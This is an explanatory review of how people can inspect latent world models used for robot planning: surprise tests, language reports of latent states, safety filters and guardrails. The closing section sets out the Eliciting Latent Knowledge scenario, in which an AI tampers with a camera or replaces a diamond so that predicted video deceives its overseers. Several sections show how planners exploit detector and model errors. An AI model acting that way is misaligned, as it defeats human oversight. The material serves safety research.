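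$$D(\hat u) \le \hat D(\hat u) + g \le \hat D(u^*) + g \le D(u^*) + 2g$$

The middle step holds because the planner chose $\hat u$ for its low predicted distance. $g$ can be large even when the average error on recorded data is small, because the search also tries plans unlike anything in the recordings. In experiments with planners of the LeWorldModel type, planning success had a rank correlation of 0.024 with prediction loss on held-out recordings and 0.62 with the accuracy of rollouts on states the planner could reach. Both figures are rough because there were only three training runs per setting.

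The search also favours plans whose results the model overrates, because an error that makes a bad plan look good makes it more likely to be chosen. The chosen plan, which a person would most want to inspect, is therefore more likely than a random plan to have an overly optimistic prediction.

A model can choose an action based on a rollout that turns out to be wrong. LeWorldModel, for example, can move the arm because it wrongly predicts that the vase will stay upright. DreamerV3's policy chooses its action without a rollout, so any rollout is only a separate forecast of what might follow. TD-MPC2 lies in between, because its choice depends on both a short rollout and a value estimate that may outweigh the predicted rewards.

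### Surprise as a test of prediction

LRC uses recordings in which the world behaves normally. In another kind of test, researchers show the model an impossible event and check whether its prediction error, $\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - \mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1}) \rVert$, goes up. They call this error surprise. The method, known as violation of expectation, comes from psychologists who measured how long infants looked at possible and impossible events.

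Maes and colleagues ran a test of this kind in the earlier experiment, where they moved objects to random places or recoloured them. Only the moves raised LeWorldModel's error significantly. PLDM and DINO-WM reacted to both changes in Two-Room and Push-T, but neither reacted consistently to either change in the three-dimensional Cube task. LeWorldModel did best on this test, though a jump to a random place is a very obvious violation.

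LeWorldModel's prediction error responds to changes in appearance as well as physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, gave the model wrong actions for 256 recordings per task, and separately changed colours without moving anything. Both raised the error. When they matched the two changes by how much they altered the picture, the colour change raised the error more at the two higher levels of alteration.

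The best-known positive result comes from video models that don't take actions as input. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA on pairs of videos that differed in one impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. The model predicted the embeddings of later frames from earlier ones, and the researchers classified the video with the higher prediction error as the impossible one. This method identified the correct video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, where chance is 50%. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the number of context frames that worked best for each physical property.

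V-JEPA did well on tests of whether objects continue to exist and keep their shape. A smaller version did not do significantly better than untrained networks on solidity and collisions, the properties that matter most for an arm near a vase. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a model may need to act on objects to learn about them.

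Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, built a harder benchmark with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. The table gives the accuracy they measured:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| People | not tested | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Part of the trouble may be how researchers use prediction error to judge whether a video is physically possible. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) found that the error rose and fell in nearly the same way in possible and impossible videos, so noise can easily determine which has the higher average. But trained probes don't do much better. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), they reached only about 55 to 68% on IntPhys 2 for every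 video model tested, including V-JEPA 2.

Hristov and colleagues found a more specific fault in V-JEPA 2. They rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, and in each case it either stopped at platform height or kept falling:

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher average error | Impossible, lower average error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher average error | Possible, lower average error |

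The error depended on how the ball moved, regardless of whether the movement was possible. IntPhys 2 pairs its videos similarly, so an outcome that is possible in one pair is impossible in the other. A model whose error depended only on the movement would get one pair right and the other wrong, for an accuracy of 50%.

They also tested whether surprise could work as an alarm, using a fixed error threshold set on separate scenes. The alarm went off for about 69% of the videos showing possible events, including every one in which the ball landed on the platform. A robot that stopped at each alarm would keep stopping for ordinary events. Even a reliable alarm of this kind can go off only after the real frame arrives, when the vase may already be falling.

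## Can a language model report what a video world model represents?

A rise in prediction error can trigger an alarm, but it doesn't show what went wrong. A sentence such as "the arm has hit the vase" would, and a person could ask about the vase without first training a probe for it. Researchers can already connect a video encoder to a language model that answers questions about a clip. These answers help someone inspect a world model only if they depend on its latent state, but a language model can also produce fluent answers from patterns in its training data.

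### The standard recipe

A language model converts each word or piece of a word, called a token, into a list of numbers before processing it. To add video, researchers train a small connecting network that converts the video encoder's embeddings into lists of the same length. The language model processes these along with the question, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid y_{<i},\ \text{question},\ \mathrm{connect}(\mathrm{enc}(\text{video}))\big)$$

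where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the correct caption or answer. The loss depends only on how probable the model makes the right words.

Assran and colleagues did this with V-JEPA 2, whose encoder had learned from video without any text. They first trained only the connecting network on image captions, then the full model on questions about images, and finally on captions and questions about videos. To compare encoders, they froze four of them and connected each to the same language model, with 7 billion weights and 18 million training samples:

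| Frozen encoder | Input it was built for | Learned from text? | Average of seven video benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Images | No | 45.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images | Yes | 48.1 |
| Perception Encoder | Images | Yes | 49.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video | No | 52.3 |

A language model can therefore use embeddings from an encoder that was trained without text. But the comparison doesn't show that leaving text out helps, because DINOv2 also learned without text and came last. V-JEPA 2 processes several frames together, and its lead was clearest on benchmarks about motion and the order of events.

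Assran and colleagues then used 88.5 million samples and Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights. This version averaged 59.5, compared with 56.7 for PerceptionLM, whose training recipe they followed. It scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, a broad test of video understanding, but only 40.3% on TOMATO, which tests reasoning about motion and time. On MVP, where the model must answer the same question correctly for two nearly identical videos, it scored 44.5%.

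### Information that the answer does not use

A low score on motion questions could mean that the encoder has lost the motion or that the language model does not use it. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, separated the two with 540 questions about speed. Each video shows the same clip twice at once, with the copies running at equal or different speeds, and there are three possible answers (faster, slower or the same). They trained linear probes at several stages of a model with about 2 billion weights, and compared them with the answer the model gave:

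| Stage | Trained on captions and questions | Transformed clips added |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen V-JEPA encoder (probe) | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Connecting network (probe) | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| Inside the language model, where the answer begins (probe) | 47–54% | about 96% in the later layers |
| The model's answer | 33.7% | 92.8% |

The model in the middle column answered at chance, which is a third of the time, although a linear probe could read the speed from its input. It gave the same answer to a clip and a re-timed copy of it 89% of the time.

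Training on captions does not correct this because captions rarely depend on speed. "A robot arm pushes a block" describes a clip equally well at half speed, so using the speed would not help the language model predict the caption. Many questions in the usual training sets can also be answered from a single frame.

To make the transformed clips in the last column, Kim and colleagues altered public videos so that the correct answer depends on the change. They reversed the videos, mirrored them, changed their speed, repeated an action several times or cut the clip before the action ended. In most of the fourteen such constructions they used, the transformation itself determines the correct answer, so nobody has to label the result. These clips made up about 6% of the training samples.

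In one example, a person opens a rice cooker, and in the reversed copy the same person closes it. Let the model's score for "opens" be $m + d$ for the original and $m - d$ for the copy. Here $m$ comes from what the two clips share, such as the kitchen and the cooker, and $d$ from what reversal changes. The loss on the pair is

$$L = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-(m+d)}\big) + \log\!\big(1 + e^{\,m-d}\big)$$

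If the model ignores the direction of time, $d = 0$, and the lowest possible loss is $2\log 2$, or about 1.39, the same as for guessing. With $d = 2$, the loss is 0.25 when $m = 0$ and 0.36 when $m = 1$. Recognising the kitchen cannot help, so training has to increase $d$. (The speed questions do not come in explicit pairs. There the training set only balances the answers, so that no kind of scene goes with one answer more often than another.)

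### The encoder still matters

To find out how much of the gain depends on V-JEPA, Kim and colleagues repeated the training with SigLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures to captions. SigLIP encodes each frame separately, so reversing a video only reorders its embeddings. In V-JEPA, reversal changes the embeddings themselves, in a similar direction across videos.

| Encoder and training | Unseen speed ratios, early in training | Speed questions in standard benchmarks, early in training | Average of twelve scores, end of training |
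|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, captions and questions | 35.0% | 34.0% | 58.5 |
| SigLIP, transformed clips added | 34.8% | 45.4% | 62.1 |
| V-JEPA, captions and questions | 33.5% | 32.4% | 61.5 |
| V-JEPA, transformed clips added | 91.5% | 65.3% | 66.0 |

The first column of scores covers the same 540 items as before, scored slightly differently. By the end of training, SigLIP with the transformed clips had reached 55.7% on these items and V-JEPA had reached 98.7%. SigLIP's embeddings therefore contain some information about speed in how the frames relate to each other, but the language model needs much longer to learn to use it.

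Adding more questions about time did not work. When Kim and colleagues replaced the transformed clips with ordinary labelled questions about time, or with one question about whether a clip runs forwards or backwards, accuracy on the benchmark speed questions stayed between 31% and 33%.

Their model with 4 billion weights averaged 72.1 over twelve scores from eleven benchmarks. The best open model of that size averaged 61.1, and the best open model with 8 billion weights averaged 64.8. Part of the lead comes from benchmarks close to the training material. Without the three scores where the gap was especially large, the lead over the best open model of the same size shrinks from 11 points to about 4. A version using the same Llama model as Assran and colleagues averaged 68.2 on six shared benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for their V-JEPA 2 version, after training on about a twentieth as many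 samples. The V-JEPA 2 version still scored higher on PerceptionTest, with 84.0% compared with 75.0%.

The near-perfect speed scores also come from questions worded as they were in training. On questions from natural benchmarks, the 4-billion-weight model answered correctly for both the original and the reversed video only 47.7% of the time. Open models of its size scored at most 35.4%.

### Predicting the meaning of an answer

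The models so far produce an answer one token at a time. Chen, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *VL-JEPA*, instead trained a predictor to compute the embedding of the whole answer:

$$\hat s = \mathrm{pred}\big(\mathrm{enc}(\text{video}),\ \text{question}\big), \qquad s = \mathrm{enc}_{\text{text}}(\text{answer})$$

The encoder is a frozen V-JEPA 2, and the predictor starts from eight layers of a small Llama model. Training uses a contrastive loss, with other answers as the wrong candidates. A separate decoder turns $\hat s$ into words when someone needs them. To choose from a fixed set of answers, the program skips the decoder and picks the answer whose embedding is closest to $\hat s$.

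Chen and colleagues give the example of asking what will happen if someone flips a light switch down. "The lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both good answers, but they share no words, so a model that predicts tokens has to learn them as separate targets. If the text encoder places them close together, a model that predicts embeddings only has to learn one region. With the same video encoder and training data, a model that predicted embeddings scored 14.8 on captioning with about half as many trainable weights as a model that predicted tokens, which scored 7.1.

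The embeddings can also be used to decide when to produce a new description. In recordings of people carrying out practical tasks, Chen and colleagues divided the stream of embeddings into stretches with little change and decoded once per stretch, at its midpoint. Decoding 0.35 times a second this way matched the quality of decoding once a second at fixed intervals, with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. This reduction would be smaller or harder to achieve on a live robot, because the program can't find a stretch's midpoint until the stretch has ended.

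Merging different wordings can also merge different facts. In a sunny room, the lamp can go off without the room going dark. Chen and colleagues tested the text encoder on sets of three sentences, two with the same meaning and one with a changed detail. The encoder passes if the two matching sentences are more similar to each other than either is to the third, which would happen a third of the time by chance:

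| Changed detail | Before fine-tuning on questions | After |
|---|---|---|
| An object replaced by another | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| A relation replaced by another | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| Two objects swapped | 42.0% | 29.8% |
| Spatial wording (a second benchmark) | 35.9% | 34.2% |

The version before fine-tuning had the best average among the text encoders compared, so this weakness is common. For the robot's table, such an embedding would probably distinguish "vase" from "cup" but might barely distinguish "the arm is behind the vase" from "the vase is behind the arm".

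Uncertain outcomes are another problem because squared error leads a predictor, like a decoder, to output an average of the possible targets. According to *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026), this average is suitable only when it is representative of those targets. If the vase is equally likely to stand or fall, the average may not correspond to either sentence. VL-JEPA uses a contrastive loss instead of squared error, but it also outputs a single embedding, and a decoder could turn an ambiguous embedding into a definite statement.

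### From a sentence to a latent state

Language can also go into a world model. Barbeau and colleagues, whose decoded goals appeared earlier, trained one predictor for two jobs. Given an action, it predicts the next latent state. Given an instruction and a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1, it predicts the state that fraction of the way to the finished task. The training examples for the second job are recorded demonstrations with instructions but no motor commands. If a demonstration has frames $0$ to $G-1$, and the model starts from frame $j$ and has to predict frame $k$, then

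$$\rho = \frac{k-j}{G-1-j}$$

For "push the block to its spot", $\rho = 0.5$ might give a state with the block halfway across the table. To plan, the program predicts several such subgoals and looks for actions whose rollout $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_H$ passes close to each:

$$J \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda^k \min_{h}\, \lVert \hat z_h - z^{\text{sub}}_k \rVert^2$$

The factor $\lambda$ is at most 1 and can give nearer subgoals more weight. The actual cost uses a smoothed minimum. The program predicts new subgoals each time it replans. Barbeau and colleagues report that this method outperformed planners that use a goal image, and that on long, curved routes past hazards its success rate was more than double that of a policy that imitated the same demonstrations.

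A sentence can set a useful goal only if the latent state contains the objects named in the sentence. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* tests this in scenes with several small objects. In these scenes, LeWorldModel succeeded in only 3 of 1,200 trials even with a goal image, and probes could not recover the pusher or the objects from its latent state. Training the encoder to retain information about the action let probes recover both. A small network could then turn a sentence into a goal for the frozen world model. With these goals, the planner succeeded in 84% of navigation trials, compared with 100% with a goal image.

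In that work, the researchers also tested whether the sentence matters by swapping the named zone with a decoy. The pusher ended closer to the named zone in all 300 episodes. Pushing was harder. On the medium and hard levels, a single sentence led to success in 4% of trials, and a series of sentences for the separate stages raised this to 25%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkJEPA*, use a vision-language model to guide the predictor. A V-JEPA encoder processes every frame of a short stretch of video, while the vision-language model receives a few frames spread over the whole clip. Features from the vision-language model's inner layers then adjust the predictor's layers. The method uses these features because producing text compresses details such as contact and exact paths into a form suited to words. ThinkJEPA outperformed the other forecasting models in the paper's tests, including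 on predicting hand movements. However, the guidance consists of numbers, so it gives a person nothing new to read.

Two other models connect language to the predictor more directly. *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes actions in words and builds the predictor on a language model. The resulting model planned about as well as a comparable video generator and was 13.9 times faster. *V-JEPA Policy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the predictor the task instruction. Pretraining it on robot videos with instructions, but without motor commands, raised success on two real two-armed tasks from 45% to 80%.

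A model that predicts from an instruction is trained on examples of what happened when someone was carrying out the task, so its predictions need careful interpretation. If the instruction is to put the block on its spot, the model may predict that the block will end up there, regardless of what the arm's planned movements would do to the vase.

### Describing what has not happened yet

V-JEPA-LM describes clips that the encoder has processed. A language model used to inspect a plan would have to describe predicted latent states. These can differ from the encodings it was trained on, a problem that also affects decoders. Good answers about observed video are therefore only weak evidence that the model would describe plans accurately.

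Some models do describe future events in words, based on observed video. After fine-tuning, VL-JEPA included the correct next action in a cooking video among its top five guesses 34.2% of the time when predicting one second ahead and 11.7% when predicting ten seconds ahead. V-JEPA 2, with an encoder of the same size, reached 32.7% and 7.1%. But these forecasts are about what a person will probably do next, and they can't be used to compare the results of two plans for a robot.

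Few tests use predicted states that depend on a robot's actions. *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. A robot policy proposed several plans, a frozen DreamerV3 predicted the latent states each would lead to, and a linear layer passed these states to a Llama model with 11 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned the layer and the language model to narrate what the robot would do, for example how it would grasp a cup. The language model then chose the plan whose narration best suited the user's request.

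This improved the original policy by over 30%, and the system did about 40% better than versions in which a vision-language model had to predict the results of actions without the world model. Wu and colleagues also report that the language model could recognise fine details from the latent states that it missed in decoded images. However, DreamerV3 learns by reconstruction, so these results do not show that the method would work with a JEPA. The system could also choose better plans even if some details of the narration were wrong.

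Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded World Model*, test something narrower with a predictor that has no pixel loss. They start from a frozen model that already places videos and sentences in a shared space, and train a predictor to compute the embeddings of a future clip from the current frame and a planned movement. The frozen model then scores how well each predicted clip matches an instruction. In 288 new simulated tasks, the robot had to choose among twelve movements:

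| What the planner compared with the instruction | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of the true future clip | 93% |
| Predicted embeddings | 87% |
| A single predicted summary embedding per clip | 61% |
| Generated video, encoded again | 17% |
| The predictor's input, with no prediction | 9% |

The scores depend on the prediction, since they nearly vanish without it and rise only a little when the true future replaces it. The drop from 87% to 61% suggests that predicting only a summary, as VL-JEPA does for text, can discard details that a new instruction needs. Li and colleagues' planner could also in principle compare each predicted clip with "the vase is standing" and "the vase has fallen". But it can only rank sentences that someone supplies, so it would not mention the vase unless someone asked about it.

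*Semantic World Models* (2025) instead trains a vision-language model to answer questions about the future, given an image and a series of actions. The answer is the prediction, so the model has no separate latent forecast to report.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether a language model's open-ended descriptions of a JEPA planner's predicted states match what happened, for planners such as V-JEPA 2-AC or LeWorldModel.

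### Whose knowledge is in the report?

A language model has learned that vases usually stay upright and break when they fall, so it can write a plausible report without using the latent state. If the vase stays upright in 95% of the test recordings, a model that always reports "the vase is still standing" will be correct 95% of the time.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found this problem in methods that use one language model to describe the internal states of another. In a typical task, the first model processes text that mentions a country, and the second has to name the country's currency from the first model's internal states. They compared two such methods with a model that received only the original text and the question:

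| Model | Better method, with internal states | Other method, with internal states | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Good scores on these tasks therefore do not show that a method reveals the first model's knowledge, because the second model could recover the text from the internal states and answer from its own knowledge. When Li and colleagues gave the two models different knowledge, the descriptions often reflected the second model's. This is only an analogy for video, but a language model connected to a world model could also answer from its own knowledge instead of the world model's.

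Several controls could reveal it on the robot's table:

| Control | If the report depends on the latent state | If it comes from expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the latent state with one from an unrelated scene | The report follows the new scene | The report hardly changes |
| Use two scenes that differ only in whether the vase has fallen | The answers differ | The answers are the same |
| Remove the part of the latent state that encodes the vase | Accuracy on the vase falls | Accuracy stays the same |
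| Replace the prediction with the encoding of what actually followed | The report changes if the prediction was wrong | The report stays the same |

Kim and colleagues ran versions of the second and third controls on observed video. Before they added transformed clips, their model usually failed the second control, giving 89% of re-timed clips the same answer as the original. For the third, they removed eight directions associated with speed from the improved model's visual tokens. Accuracy on new combinations of speed and scene fell from 98.9% to 65.7%, but only to 97.2% when they removed random directions that carried as much of the signal. When they replaced each clip with copies of its middle frame, so that nothing moved, accuracy on their held-out tests fell to about 38%, close to chance.

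A probe trained on the same scenes helps locate the source of a failure. If the probe can distinguish a fallen vase from a standing one and the language model cannot, the information is in the latent state but the report does not reflect it.

The hardest control to pass would use a world that contradicts ordinary expectations. Suppose someone glues the vase to the table and trains the world model on recordings in which the arm hits the vase without knocking it over. The language model and its connecting network must not train on those recordings, or they could learn the exception too. If a probe shows that the world model predicts an upright vase but the report describes a fall, the fall came from the language model.

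## What can a person still check before a plan is carried out?

Before the arm moves, the robot's owner may want more than a written report that could come from a language model's expectations. To approve a plan, a reviewer needs to know what outcome the model predicts, what else the plan would change, which goal the planner is pursuing, and how uncertain the forecast is. Different world models supply different parts of this:

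| | Model that predicts pixels | Self-prediction with rewards, such as TD-MPC2 | JEPA planner, such as LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | A video of the plan | Predicted rewards, and a value for what follows | A distance from the goal picture |
| Side effects | Visible, if the model predicts them and the camera would show them | Only those that change the reward or value | Mixed into the distance, with no label |
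| Goal | A reward or a goal picture, depending on the planner | The reward function, if the reviewer has it | The goal picture |
| Uncertainty | Differences between sampled videos, if the model can generate several | Spread among the value heads | None from a single model |

With a JEPA planner, the goal is the easiest part for a person to check, because it is a photograph anyone can look at. But the photograph doesn't show how much each difference from it will count, since that depends on the embedding. It can also include details that nobody meant to be part of the goal. If someone takes a vase off the table before photographing the finished task, a plan that sweeps the vase out of view may end closer to the goal than one that leaves it standing.

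A common way to estimate a world model's uncertainty is to train several predictors and measure how much they disagree. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show how this can fail. They trained a DreamerV3 world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictors still disagreed little there, although their predictions were wrong, and the safety methods used for comparison let the car crash. Cao and Bansal's own method becomes more cautious as surprise, the model's error in predicting the next latent state, grows. It reduced failures in simulation and on a real robot. But surprise can be measured only after the robot acts, which is too late for someone approving a plan, and it cannot reveal errors about an object that the encoder leaves out.

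Replanning also makes each approval short-lived. V-JEPA 2-AC makes 18 plans during an 18-step pick-and-place task. Bansal and colleagues found that a controller trained to reach the goal at the end of each plan often kept postponing its arrival, because every new plan reset the deadline. A reviewer who checked any one of those plans would have expected the robot to reach the goal.

### Two plans with the same score

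Return to the made-up embeddings of three numbers, with the goal picture at $z_g = (1.0,\ 0.5,\ 0.3)$, and compare two plans:

| Plan | Final prediction | Squared distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A: the block stops a little short, and the vase stands | (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.04 + 0 + 0 = 0.04 |
| B: the block reaches its spot, and the vase falls | (1.0, 0.5, 0.1) | 0 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.04 |

The planner has no reason to prefer A. The score measures only how far a prediction is from the goal, so a fallen vase can cost exactly as much as a slightly misplaced block. The two predictions still differ from each other, so a probe or a decoder might reveal the fall even though the score does not. This is a favourable case, because both the encoder and the predictor have handled the vase correctly. In other cases there is less to find:

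| What happens to the information about the fall | Goal distance | Probe, detector or decoder applied to the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder keeps the vase and the predictor forecasts the fall | Rises, but another plan can have the same total | Can reveal the fall, if its training included falls |
| The encoder keeps the vase but the predictor misses the fall | No penalty for the fall | Indicates a standing vase until the camera records the real one |
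| The arm hides the fallen vase in the last frame | Possibly no penalty | Can reveal the fall if applied to every step |
| The encoder drops the vase | No penalty for the fall | Cannot reveal it before or after it happens |

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) found the last case in a trained JEPA whose planner steers a simulated ball through a maze with one movable block. They built 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball, goal and action, but the block was in a different place, so the action caused a collision in one scene and was safe in the other.

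The block was visible in the camera images, but the latent state barely changed with its position. The two scenes in a pair were typically about 0.001% as far apart in latent space as scenes from different pairs. Mootz and colleagues then trained a classifier on the latent state to refuse dangerous actions. It classified both scenes the same way in all 600 pairs, and in 116 of them it accepted the action that caused a collision. A larger classifier would hardly have helped, because any function gives the same output for the same input.

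### The case for explicit guardrails

LeCun argues that planning with explicit costs makes a system easier to control. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". His planner minimises a task cost together with guardrail costs, which training cannot change and which apply to every predicted state:

$$J(a_{1:H}) = C_{\text{task}}(\hat z_H) + \sum_{t=1}^{H} G(\hat z_t)$$

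Let $G$ be the estimated probability that the vase has fallen. Suppose it is 0.01 at the end of plan A, 0.90 at the end of plan B, and zero at all earlier steps. The cost is now 0.05 for plan A and 0.94 for plan B, so the planner chooses A.

A reviewer can read the list of costs, add one without retraining the world model, and see what each contributed to a plan's score before the robot moves, which is an advantage over a policy network that outputs actions directly. Checking every step of the plan also helps when the arm hides the vase at the end. LeCun's design can also represent several possible futures, so the planner could prepare for the worst of them.

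The slides describe a design and do not test any guardrails. AMI Labs, a company co-founded by LeCun, similarly describes world models that ignore unpredictable details and agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails". These aims are compatible only if the guardrails never depend on details that the model ignores. For example, a model might ignore whether a nudged vase will tip over because that is hard to predict, even though it matters to the vase's owner.

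*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) makes this requirement explicit. In its framework, a verifier uses a world model to check a system against a safety specification. The world model may leave things out, but it should cover every future effect relevant to the specification. The robot's model can therefore omit the leaves but must include the vase if the specification mentions it. The verifier also needs a definition of which latent states count as "the vase has fallen".

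### A guardrail needs a detector

The entries of a learned embedding have no fixed meaning, so researchers usually train a detector instead of writing $G$ as a formula. A designer could write the formula if the latent state listed the vase's tilt in degrees. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a classifier, either with the world model or afterwards, to label latent states as failures or not. In *AnySafe* (2025), a person supplies a picture of the forbidden outcome, and the system avoids latent states that are too similar to it. A photograph of a fallen vase might be enough if the encoder preserves information about the vase.

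Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels. The first trained only a classifier on the planner's latent state, the second also trained the world model on the labels, and the third trained a separate encoder on the labels alone. In each case, they set the threshold so that the filter would accept about 2% of dangerous actions. When the filter refused an action, the ball braked.

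| What the safety labels train | Scene pairs told apart | Block collisions accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on the planner's latent state | 0% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| The world model as well | 10% | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| A separate encoder | 86% | 3% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% target for dangerous actions overall, but the first filter accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. A low error rate averaged over all dangers can therefore hide a high error rate for one object.

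The separate encoder did best, and with it the planner reached as many goals as with no filter, but it needs many examples of collisions. Its training data contained 96,000 actions, and about one in six of all recorded actions led to a collision. Collecting such data is easy in a simulator, but on a real table it could break a vase. The results come from one maze and one kind of world model, and the filter judged only the next five pushes, not a whole plan.

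The 2% target also holds only for actions like the random ones used to set the threshold, and a planner does not choose actions at random. Suppose that a tenth of the candidate plans knock over the vase and the detector misses 1% of those. One candidate in a thousand then knocks it over undetected. If the errors are independent, a batch of 300 candidates contains at least one such plan with a probability of $1 - 0.999^{300}$, or about 26%. LeWorldModel's search on Push-T scores 9,000 candidates, which would include about nine such plans. If going through the vase is the shortest route, the planner may choose one of them. The search also draws new candidates close to its best ones, so after the detector misses one such plan, the search may find many more.

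Bansal and colleagues limit a similar problem, in which planning exploits errors in the world model. They fit a probability model to recorded actions and, during training, penalise their controller for proposing actions less typical than 95% of the recorded ones. This discourages unusual actions, but a typical action can still cause damage, such as a push that knocks over a vase.

Another option, used by Mootz and colleagues, is to run the detector only after the search, to accept or reject the winning plan. The search then cannot favour plans that the detector wrongly accepts. But if the planner proposes new plans until one passes, each one is another chance for the detector to miss a problem.

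A detector may also give a planner too little warning. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports that safety values based on a classifier tend to stay flat and then jump, so a planner that follows gradients gets almost no signal on the flat parts. The paper's method trains smoother detectors without additional labels.

### Four repairs

Developers could make plans easier to check in several ways:

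| Repair | Extra cost | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a decoder for audits | One more network, with the world model unchanged | Decoded subgoals revealed a planner's fault on Push-T | Can draw a vase that the latent state does not contain |
| Add named quantities as prediction targets | A sensor or labels for each quantity, and retraining | Made a gripper's rotation readable, but mass became readable without improving forecasts | Covers only what someone thought to name |
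| Use object-based latent states | An encoder that separates objects | Planning almost as good as with image patches, and much faster | Little use if the vase has no separate representation |
| Replay the chosen plan in a pixel model | A second, usually larger model, and one video per plan | Little direct evidence | The second model can be wrong too |

The decoder is the easiest fix, but it cannot restore information that the encoder has dropped. Extra prediction targets can sometimes restore it, although adding safety labels to the training loss restored very little in the maze.

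Object-based states would change the guardrail. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen encoder that sorts image features into a few "slots", each meant to describe one object. During training, it hides an object's recent history so that the predictor has to infer it from the other objects. On Push-T, its planner succeeded in 88.7% of trials, compared with 91.3% for DINO-WM, but took about 11 minutes for 50 trials, compared with 96 minutes for DINO-WM.

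Nam and colleagues still score plans by the final distance to the goal, summed over all slots, so plans A and B could still tie. But if one slot describes the vase, a designer could add a cost for that slot alone:

$$G_{\text{vase}} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert \hat s_t^{\,\text{vase}} - s_0^{\,\text{vase}} \rVert^2$$

Here $s_0^{\,\text{vase}}$ is the slot's current value. The cost rises whenever the plan changes the vase, and nobody has to train a detector on falls. Nam and colleagues did not test such a cost. It would work only if the encoder gave the vase its own slot and a person identified that slot. Their Push-T model has only four slots, and they acknowledge that a weak object encoder limits performance.

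A reviewer can also use a model without slots to look for side effects, by comparing the plan with doing nothing. *Do-JEPA* (2026) trains a model to predict the difference between the latent state after an action and the latent state after a reference action. The leaves outside the window should largely cancel out, because they move in both futures. This training reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% on a model of the LeWorldModel type. It requires two runs from the same starting state, which is easy in a simulator but hard on a real table. From a large difference, the reviewer can also learn only that something will change, not that it will be the vase.

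A pixel model can also help check a plan chosen by a JEPA. The JEPA quickly searches thousands of candidates, and the slower pixel model generates a video of only the plan it selects. The search doesn't use the pixel model's scores, so it can't exploit that model's errors. If the video shows the vase falling, the reviewer has good reason to stop the robot and look more closely. A video of the vase standing is weaker evidence that the plan is safe, because both models may have learned from recordings with few falls. No one appears to have measured how many accidents this combination would catch with a JEPA planner.

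### Can pixels be trusted more?

Defenders of latent prediction can reply that predicted images can also mislead people. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a strong version of this problem. An AI guards a diamond by searching for actions whose predicted camera video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the predicted video would correctly show what the camera records even though the diamond was gone.

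Eliciting Latent Knowledge considers training a "reporter" to answer questions from the predictor's internal state, using cases where people are sure of the answer. Two reporters would do equally well in training. One translates the predictor's information about the diamond, and the other works out what a person watching the video would believe. They give different answers only when the video deceives people, which is when the answer matters most. A vase detector trained on labels from camera frames has the same ambiguity. It might respond to a fallen vase or to a vase that looks fallen to the camera, and these differ when the arm blocks the view.

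Pixel prediction still has one advantage in this example. Christiano and colleagues argue that a model which correctly predicts the video after tampering must contain information about the tampering, though that information is difficult to extract. A JEPA does not have to predict the video, so it may contain no information about the vase at all, in which case even an honest reporter could not tell a person what happened to it.

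Pictures from inside a model can omit things too. In *TACIT*, Medeiros (2026) built a model that gradually turns a picture of a maze into a picture of its solution, working entirely in pixels so that people could watch the process. The solution stayed invisible for the first 68% of the process, then appeared along the whole path almost at once. These pictures are stages of a computation rather than predictions of future moments, but they show that working in pixels does not by itself make a model's reasoning visible.

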